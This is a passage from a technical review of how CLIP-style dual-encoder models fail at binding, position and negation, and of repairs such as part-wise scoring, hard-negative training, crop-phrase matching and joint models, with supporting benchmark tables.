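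If a true part has a similarity of 0.29, a false one has 0.24 and $c = 0.6$, the combined score is $0.53/1.79$, or 0.296, which is higher than the true part's score alone. With this value of $c$, any false detail that scores at least 79% as high as the true part raises the total. CLIP's similarities lie in a narrow range, as in the robot experiment with stickers, so plausible false details often score that high.

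Alshehri and colleagues found that real caption embeddings behave much like sums, though not exact ones. When they approximated the embeddings of two-object captions by a weighted sum of the single-object embeddings, the first object had 51% to 53% of the weight. The match score for "A and B" should follow the lower of the two single scores, because "and" requires both objects, but it followed their average more closely.

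Even a perfect model could prefer a partly false caption, because the score rises with how well a caption predicts the picture. Suppose a photo shows a log on an African savannah, with no zebras in sight. To use invented numbers, savannah scenes might make up one in 1,000 pictures captioned "a log" and half of those captioned "a log and zebras". If the zebras are out of sight in one in 50 of the savannah scenes with the second caption, a picture like this one is ten times as likely under the false caption ($0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ against 0.001).

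Kargi and colleagues instead attribute the failure to training, which compares whole captions and never checks the parts. When they fine-tuned CLIP to score each correct part above a slightly altered one, it scored the true caption higher than the false one 76.4% of the time. This shows that the failure isn't inevitable, though fine-tuning didn't eliminate it.

### Scoring the parts separately

Alshehri and colleagues leave both encoders unchanged and replace the way CLIP combines the evidence. A language model first splits the caption into objects and notes which should be present or absent and whether "and" or "or" joins them. CLIP scores the picture against each object separately. A sigmoid turns each similarity $s_i$ into an estimated probability that the object is present:

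$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-30(s_i - 0.22)}}$$

If the caption says that the object is absent, the method uses $1 - p_i$ instead. For "and", it combines two values by the harmonic mean, $2/(1/p_1 + 1/p_2)$, which is low if either value is low. For "or", it uses a formula close to the larger value. Finally, it adjusts CLIP's original score $s$ for the whole caption:

$$s' = s + \frac{1}{30}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{m}{1-m}\right]$$

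Here $q$ is the combined value, and $m$, the plain average of the $p_i$, represents what CLIP does by itself. For captions without "no", "or" or a joining "and", $q$ equals $m$ and the score doesn't change.

For example, a user might search for "umbrella and no person". One photo shows both, with similarities of 0.28 for the umbrella and 0.27 for the person. Another shows only an umbrella, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.18. For the first photo, $q$ is 0.30 and $m$ is 0.84, so its score falls by 0.083. For the second, $q$ is 0.81 and $m$ is 0.54, so its score rises by 0.043. If CLIP originally scored them 0.30 and 0.26, the new scores are 0.22 and 0.30, and the photo without a person ranks first.

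| Test | CLIP | CLIP, by parts | SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR-Bench, two captions | 58.3% | 85.5% | 65.0% | 90.7% |
| NegBench, MS COCO, four captions | 39.3% | 60.3% | 27.2% | 65.2% |
| NegBench, VOC2007, four captions | 38.7% | 73.3% | 27.1% | 87.2% |
| Search with negated queries, right photo in top five | 48.0% | 50.8% | 64.1% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary search, right photo in top five | 55.3% | 55.2% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

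The method barely affects ordinary search, while models fine-tuned on negation rank many ordinary results differently. The large gains on NegBench are the strongest evidence for the method, because other researchers built that test, whereas Alshehri and colleagues built FACTOR-Bench around the same logical operators that their method computes. The gain on negated searches is only about 3 points. Most of the wording in those queries is an ordinary description of the photo, so handling "no" correctly can improve the ranking only a little.

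The method also depends on how well CLIP recognises single objects. On FACTOR-Bench, the method reached 90.4% where CLIP reliably detected every object in the caption and 76.0% where CLIP detected at least one poorly. Most tests involved only one or two objects, although the method also worked on a small set of captions with three. Alshehri and colleagues leave attributes, relations and counting for later work. Extending the method to these would mean scoring phrases like "three dogs" or "a mug under a table", which CLIP doesn't score reliably even by themselves.

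## Can better training or a different score remove these failures?

The linear map, mean-erasure, scoring by parts and the typographic defences all repair a CLIP model after training. *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that no amount of training can remove the need for such repairs in a model with the same design, because a space in which cosine similarity identifies objects correctly cannot also represent binding, position or negation.

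### The impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues imagine perfect encoders that can place any image or text anywhere on the unit sphere. They restrict themselves to a small world with no more kinds of object than the embedding has entries, and give each kind one standard picture and one name. If no arrangement works there, they reason, none can work for the real world, which includes this one. They set four conditions:

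- Objects: a picture scores higher with the name of something it shows than with the name of something it doesn't. Two pictures of the same object in different colours or places are more alike than pictures of different objects.
- Binding: a black dog with a white cat gets a different embedding from a white dog with a black cat, and a red car is closer to the word "red" than a black car is.
- Position: pictures with the same objects in different places get different embeddings, and pictures that share a location or relation are closer together than pictures that don't.
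- Negation: "dog" is less similar to "not dog" than to any other text, and "not dog" is closer to "not cat" than "dog" is to "cat", since most pictures fit both negated texts.

According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of these conditions together. The proofs show only that the first condition conflicts with each of the others.

For binding, the proof starts with a picture of two objects. Let $o_1, \dots, o_M$ be the embeddings of the single-object pictures and $v$ the embedding of a picture showing the first two objects. Kang and colleagues choose the $v$ that is as similar as possible to $o_1$ and $o_2$ and as dissimilar as possible to the rest, so it maximises

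$$v\cdot o_1 + v\cdot o_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} v\cdot o_j = v\cdot\Big(2o_1 + 2o_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} o_j\Big)$$

If the objects' embeddings point evenly in all directions, the last sum is about zero. The best embedding $v$ for a picture of two objects is then $o_1 + o_2$, rescaled to length one. This result is called the superposition lemma.

Next comes colour. Pictures of a dog in different colours must stay close together, so the embedding of a black dog is the dog's embedding $d$, slightly shrunk, plus a small vector for the colour. Kang and colleagues take this small vector to be a multiple of the text embedding of "black", $b$:

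$$\text{black dog} = (1-\delta)\,d + p\,b$$

The embedding must have length one, which fixes $p$ once $\delta$ and the similarity between $d$ and $b$ are known. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a similarity of 0.2, for example, $p$ is 0.29. If black is equally typical of dogs and cats, $p$ is the same for both animals. White gets its own text embedding $w$ and its own multiple $q$. Adding the parts for the two pictures gives

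$$\underbrace{(1-\delta)d + p\,b}_{\text{black dog}} + \underbrace{(1-\delta)c + q\,w}_{\text{white cat}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-\delta)d + q\,w}_{\text{white dog}} + \underbrace{(1-\delta)c + p\,b}_{\text{black cat}}$$

where $c$ is the cat's embedding. The two pictures get the same embedding, so no score computed from it could tell them apart.

The proof for position uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first picture matches the second in where the objects are in the frame, and the third in which object is on the left. Each picture's embedding has a small positional part. Kang and colleagues move this part towards the captions that are true of the picture and away from those that are false. The second and third pictures have opposite sets of true captions, so their positional parts point in opposite directions, and the first picture's positional part can't be close to both.

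For negation, they conclude that "not dog" must be the exact opposite of "dog". The two minus signs then cancel, so "not dog" and "not cat" are as similar as "dog" and "cat", which breaks the last condition.

### What the argument assumes

The conditions only require one similarity to be larger than another. The proofs instead require each embedding to make the difference as large as possible, but many other arrangements of the embeddings also meet the conditions.

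Text embeddings can satisfy all the negation conditions. Suppose the embeddings of object names are at right angles to each other and to a direction that all negated captions share. Let the embedding of "not dog" be −0.6 times that of "dog" plus 0.8 times the shared direction, and build other negations the same way. The similarity of "dog" and "not dog" is then −0.6, that of "dog" and "cat" is 0, and that of "not dog" and "not cat" is 0.64. The position proof also fails if each embedding moves towards its true captions and false captions have no effect on it.

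A small extra vector in each embedding could record which colour belongs to which animal. Suppose the embeddings of the picture of the black dog and white cat and of its caption both gain the same vector of length 0.2, perpendicular to everything else, and those of the swapped picture and caption both gain a different vector of this kind. After rescaling to length one, each picture's similarity to the names of its objects falls by only about 2%. The right caption now scores 0.038 higher than the swapped one, and at CLIP's scale of 100 the softmax favours it by almost 50 to 1. A real model would need a separate direction for each of a great many bindings. An embedding with 512 entries has room for far more than 512 nearly perpendicular directions, but the encoders would still have to learn them.

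Kang and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the colour vector is a multiple of the word's embedding. To test it, they added random noise to the vectors in a simulation and found that the two pictures' embeddings still had a cosine similarity close to 1. This is weak support because CLIP often chooses between captions on a difference of 0.01, and nearly identical embeddings can still differ enough to decide the answer.

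The argument also conflicts with measurements of CLIP. The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues linked each colour to its object, which would be impossible if pictures with swapped colours had the same embedding. The linear map reprojects the embeddings, and with it CLIP nearly always chose the right caption for simple scenes of two objects, contrary to Kang and colleagues' claim that reprojecting cannot help.

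A weaker version of the argument is plausible. A model can easily score well on object names by adding up a vector for each object, and real caption embeddings do behave much like sums. Information about binding must then be encoded in the small differences from those sums, which would explain why the image probes did worse in crowded scenes. If so, the failures come from what training rewards and how much a single vector can hold, and better training should be able to reduce them.

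### Adding wrong captions to the training

Most attempts to improve the training add hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the best-known model of this kind, NegCLIP, by fine-tuning CLIP on MS COCO with word-swapped captions added to the batches. Later methods used language models to write the wrong captions and image generators to illustrate them.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on SugarCrepe and on a stricter successor, SugarCrepe++. SugarCrepe++ gives each photo two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption. A model is right only if it scores both correct captions higher than the wrong one, and random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

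| Model | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | SugarCrepe++, replacements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.7% | 45.7% | 69.5% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 69.1% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 56.5% | 40.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.8% | 48.0% | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.7% | 49.8% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
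| C²LIP | 73.1% | 55.2% | 79.7% | 73.5% |

CE-CLIP, DAC-LLM and NegCLIP all gained about 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. On SugarCrepe++, however, CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM fell well below the original CLIP, and on swaps they did no better than guessing. They often scored a false caption above a true one that was worded differently. According to *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026), Amita Kamath and co-authors had already reported in 2024 that models trained on hard negatives can become oversensitive and misrank captions that mean the same thing. A likely cause is that the wrong captions used in training are edited versions of the original ones, so a model can lower its loss by giving any reworded caption a lower score.

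NegCLIP avoided most of this damage but lost 7.6 points on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on the much narrower MS COCO dataset probably caused part of the loss, since Koishigarina and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained their linear map on it.

### Do the gains carry over to new tests?

Hard negatives help most on tests that resemble the training captions. Learning to reject captions with swapped words made NegCLIP worse at negation. It scored 31.4% on NegBench's MS COCO questions, compared with 39.2% for CLIP ViT-B/32.

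*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiSCoR-Ctrl, a test for binding that uses computer-generated scenes of simple solids, which look nothing like web photographs. It has 1,000 examples each for colour, size, material and quantity. As in Winoground, each example pairs two images with two captions, and the test uses the group score, for which guessing gives 16.7%.

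CLIP scored 1.4%. NegCLIP scored 1.8%, and four other models with special training for such tasks scored between 1.2% and 1.7%, though all five had gained 7 to 12 points on SugarCrepe. The group score is strict because one image often matches both captions better than the other image does, so it may hide small improvements in choosing captions. But these results show no sign that the models learned a general rule for linking attributes to objects.

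Training from scratch with hard negatives doesn't clearly work better, at least on a small scale. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 3 million web pairs and averaged their scores over 11 tests of this kind. Plain CLIP training scored 37.1%, NegCLIP's method 37.6%, and a method that also uses generated images 38.3%. Their own method trains the CLIP-type model to imitate the internal vectors of a chat model that processes the same picture and caption together. It reached up to 40.4% without hard negatives. These models were weak overall, with at most 18% on ImageNet, so the differences might change with more data.

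### Training without wrong captions

Pham and colleagues trained C²LIP, the model in the last row of the table, on short phrases instead of hard negatives, because a model can usually match a long caption to its picture even if it ignores which word goes with which. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so matching "a red couch" to the right picture requires the model to connect "red" with "couch".

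They extracted such phrases from the captions of 3 million web images with a parser, then fine-tuned a SigLIP model to match each image with its phrases as well as its whole caption. A second, smaller term in the loss uses each phrase to collect information from the relevant image patches before the encoder compresses them into one vector. Both changes apply only during training, so the finished model runs the same way as before.

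The fairest baseline for C²LIP is the same SigLIP model fine-tuned on the same images in the ordinary way. C²LIP was more accurate than this baseline by 3.4 points on SugarCrepe's swaps and by about 5 to 6 points on SugarCrepe++, so its gains didn't come from rejecting paraphrases. It was also better at searching for MS COCO photos, but scored 2.4 points lower on ImageNet. Pham and colleagues suggest that a model that represents the whole scene does slightly worse when only the main object matters.

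Li, Huang and Tian also avoided hard negatives. They hid attribute and relation words in a caption and trained CLIP to fill them in from the picture, and did the reverse with image regions. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 58.7% to 73.1%. On the photos of household objects in different positions from *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, it rose only from 41.8% to 43.2%, where they report chance accuracy as 41.7%. The second result is better evidence of whether the model learned positions, because ARO's wrong captions are often absurd, while a mug is as likely to be left of a bowl as right of it.

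Both methods reduce the failures but leave plenty. Even C²LIP gets 45% of SugarCrepe++'s swaps wrong.

### Larger models

SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder do well on ImageNet but fail on BiSCoR-Ctrl almost as badly as CLIP. Miranda and colleagues measured group scores of 4.5% and 4.8% for two sizes of SigLIP 2. The smaller Perception Encoder scored 8.5%, and the largest, whose image encoder is about 20 times as large, scored 3.8%.

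Larger models are better at choosing captions for photographs, but they can be worse at choosing pictures for captions. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) tested models on the swaps in BiVLC, which adds a computer-generated picture for each of SugarCrepe's wrong captions. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right caption for both pictures in 46.5% of the examples, and the giant version of SigLIP 2 did so in 57.1%. CLIP picked the right picture for both captions in 16.2% of the examples, and SigLIP 2 in 9.2%. The researchers found that such models give generated pictures higher scores than photographs, probably because a generated picture clearly shows everything in its caption.

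On the BiSCoR-Ctrl scenes, the giant SigLIP 2 chose both captions correctly 21.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its advantage on photographs may come partly from having learned which combinations are common, such as yellow lemons. With more data and parameters, a model learns more of these common combinations, but that doesn't help on the BiSCoR-Ctrl scenes, where every combination is equally likely.

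### Matching regions to phrases

Miranda and colleagues also changed how the model computes its score, without training anything. Their method cuts the picture into overlapping crops of several sizes and splits the caption into phrases such as "black dog" and "white cat", while keeping the full caption. The same frozen encoders embed every crop and phrase. Each phrase is paired with its most similar crop, and the final score is the average of these similarities.

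After cropping, CLIP only has to recognise what is in the crop, rather than bind each colour to the right object. The whole picture of a black dog and a white cat contains a dog and something white, so it matches "white dog" quite well, but a crop of only the dog contains nothing white. In the 2025 study, splitting the caption without cropping the picture left CLIP's group score for colours at about 1%, while doing both raised it to 74.9%.

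| Model | Group score, ordinary | Group score, with crops | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.4% | 24.9% | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5% | 44.7% | 91.3% | 55.5% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 3.8% | 52.9% | 97.4% | 92.1% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5% | 47.6% | 94.9% | 68.3% | 7.1% | 20.2% |
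| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8% | 56.4% | 96.2% | 91.7% | 18.1% | 19.7% |

The last four columns give the scores with crops for each kind of swap. The newer models nearly solve colour swaps, and the largest ones nearly solve material swaps too. Scores for size and quantity remain close to chance or below it because of the method itself. The program enlarges each crop to the encoder's input size, so a small cube and a large one look the same. If a scene has three cubes and two spheres, a crop around two of the cubes matches the false phrase "two cubes".

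With real photographs, the crops bring smaller gains, mostly in choosing pictures. On BiVLC's swaps, the group score rose from 7.8% to 29.8% for the giant SigLIP 2 and from 13.7% to 17.0% for CLIP. But the share of examples in which the model chose both captions correctly fell slightly, from 57.1% to 56.3% for SigLIP 2 and from 46.5% to 44.6% for CLIP. On 171 Winoground examples that earlier researchers had judged a proper test of composition, CLIP's group score fell from 9.4% to 8.8%.

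Some of these failures come from splitting the captions badly. A language model split the natural captions, and the researchers found faulty phrases in 59% of the giant SigLIP 2's errors on BiVLC. Other captions, such as "a snake eats a bird", have no attribute to pair with an object.

### Learning to compare the parts

A small trained network can replace the fixed rules for crops and phrases. Miranda and colleagues froze CLIP's encoders and trained a four-layer Transformer on top, with 13.3 million parameters, or about 9% as many as CLIP has. Its input was the vectors for all image patches and all caption tokens. For comparison, they trained the same network on CLIP's two final embeddings alone and also fine-tuned the whole of CLIP in the usual way. All three versions learned from ordinary MS COCO captions:

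| CLIP ViT-B/32 | SugarCrepe, swaps | BiVLC, swaps (group score) | BiSCoR-Ctrl (group score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 68.9% | 20.9% | 1.4% |
| Transformer on the final embeddings | 63.5% | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| Transformer on patch and token vectors | 76.3% | 24.0% | 15.1% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because their networks and training data are the same. Only the network with access to the separate patches and tokens improved. It still did no better than guessing on BiSCoR-Ctrl, at 15.1%, though the same method raised the base Perception Encoder from 8.5% to 30.0%.

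The third row may seem surprising because Koishigarina and colleagues' probes found binding in the final embeddings of similar scenes. But they trained the probes on the same kind of scenes they tested them on, while Miranda and colleagues trained on photographs. The final embeddings seem to contain the binding in a form that a network doesn't learn to use in general from everyday captions.

Kang and colleagues built a similar repair, the dense cosine similarity map. The map is a table of the cosine similarities between up to 30 caption tokens and the 197 vectors that CLIP ViT-B/16 computes for a picture. A two-layer convolutional network, trained on about 20,000 examples, turns this table into one score without access to the picture or the text. Before scoring, the program replaces the rows for words such as "above" and "left of" with fixed random numbers, one pattern for each word, so that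 the network can recognise the words reliably.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/16 | With dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in four positions | 25% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Positions in MS COCO photos | 50% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| ARO attributes | 50% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| NegBench, MS COCO photos | 25% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
| Flower species | 1% | 67.7% | 43.7% |

Accuracy doubled on the household objects and rose by about half on positions in the MS COCO photos. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the researchers' synthetic scenes had left its accuracy on positions near chance. A good part of the gain came from the fixed rows, since a version trained on those scenes without them scored 48.6% on the household objects instead of 62.6%. The method also lowered accuracy on flower species by 24 points. On SugarCrepe's object swaps, which have longer and more natural captions, the version trained on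 synthetic scenes did no better than CLIP's 60.2%. A version that used a language model to find new relation words scored 63.8%.

In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much smaller gains from a similar scorer with about half a million parameters and no list of relation words. It matches tokens to patches under a limit that penalizes matching two words to the same region. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.3% on ARO, from 78.4% to 79.2% on SugarCrepe, and from 27.7% to 29.1% on the household objects. The last two gains could be due to chance.

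Song and colleagues also tested a score that needs no extra training, which averages each word's similarity to its best-matching patch. It did worse than ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. Adding it to CLIP's score gave a gain of up to 1.8 points, but the gain disappeared among pairs of captions with equal length, so it came from preferring shorter captions. Access to the patches is therefore not enough. A method also needs a way to match each word to its region, and the large gains so far come from tests whose captions follow simple patterns.

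### What a joint comparison costs

A dual encoder processes each picture and each text once. Comparing $n$ pictures with $m$ texts takes $n + m$ passes through the encoders and $n \times m$ dot products, which take almost no compute. A model that processes each picture together with each text needs $n \times m$ full passes.

For a shop with 8 million product photos, a dual encoder needs one text pass per query plus 8 million dot products. Kim and colleagues measured about 52 milliseconds for a model with 2 billion parameters to process one sample. If a joint model took 50 milliseconds per photo, a single query would keep one processor busy for more than four and a half days. Search systems can instead use a dual encoder to find the best 100 candidates and a joint model to reorder them. The reordering would take about five seconds, but it helps only if the right picture is among the 100.

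The repairs in this section fall between these extremes. A linear map applied only to the text embeddings leaves stored image embeddings valid and adds almost no computation. Matching crops to phrases still lets the shop embed its pictures in advance, but with 270 overlapping crops per picture, as in Miranda and colleagues' best set-up, the shop would have to store over 2 billion vectors. A vector of 512 numbers at two bytes each takes about 1 kilobyte, so storage would grow from 8 gigabytes to 2.2 terabytes. Dense maps and the small Transformer have to run on every image-caption pair, though they need far less computation than a language model. For zero-shot classification with a few dozen captions, the added computation and storage may be acceptable for any of these repairs.

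### Models that process picture and text together

Chat models that accept images do much better than CLIP on the same tests. Kim and colleagues gave several of them SugarCrepe's photos with two captions labelled A and B and asked which was correct. Because such models can favour one position, the researchers ran every question in both orders. They also tested embedding models that other developers had made by further training the same chat models to produce a single vector per input, to be compared by similarity as in CLIP:

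| Chat model | Answering the question | Embedding model made from it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 85.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 94.5% | 83.0% |

CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 73.0% on SugarCrepe overall. The drop of 11 to 20 points between the columns is the best evidence that compressing a picture and a caption into one vector each reduces accuracy, however good the network is, though the embedding training may have added to the drop. The table probably overstates how well these models handle binding, because it covers all of SugarCrepe, including the cases with added details, where the shorter caption is nearly always right. Caption order also matters, since LLaVA-1.6 was right 95.6% of the time when the correct caption came first and 74.3% when it came second.

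These chat models still depend on image encoders trained to match captions, and their developers have worried that they inherit CLIP's weaknesses. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and co-authors built a test called MMVP from pairs of visibly different photographs that CLIP embeds almost identically. The chat models of the time often gave wrong answers to simple questions about the differences.

Later results suggest that a language model can make up for much of the weakness in binding. Qwen3-VL, with its 94.5%, gets its image encoder from a dual-encoder model. Pham and colleagues measured the inheritance more directly, by training the chat model LLaVA twice with the same recipe and data, once with SigLIP's frozen image encoder and once with C²LIP's:

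| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP alone | 79.5% | 63.5% |
| C²LIP alone | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| LLaVA with SigLIP's encoder | 83.5% | 68.1% |
| LLaVA with C²LIP's encoder | 83.9% | 69.7% |

The better encoder led by 6 to 7 points when the models compared single vectors, but by only 0.4 and 1.6 points inside LLaVA. LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which evidently held much of what SigLIP's final embedding lost. Using patch vectors can't recover details that they also lack, and words written in the picture can still mislead these models.
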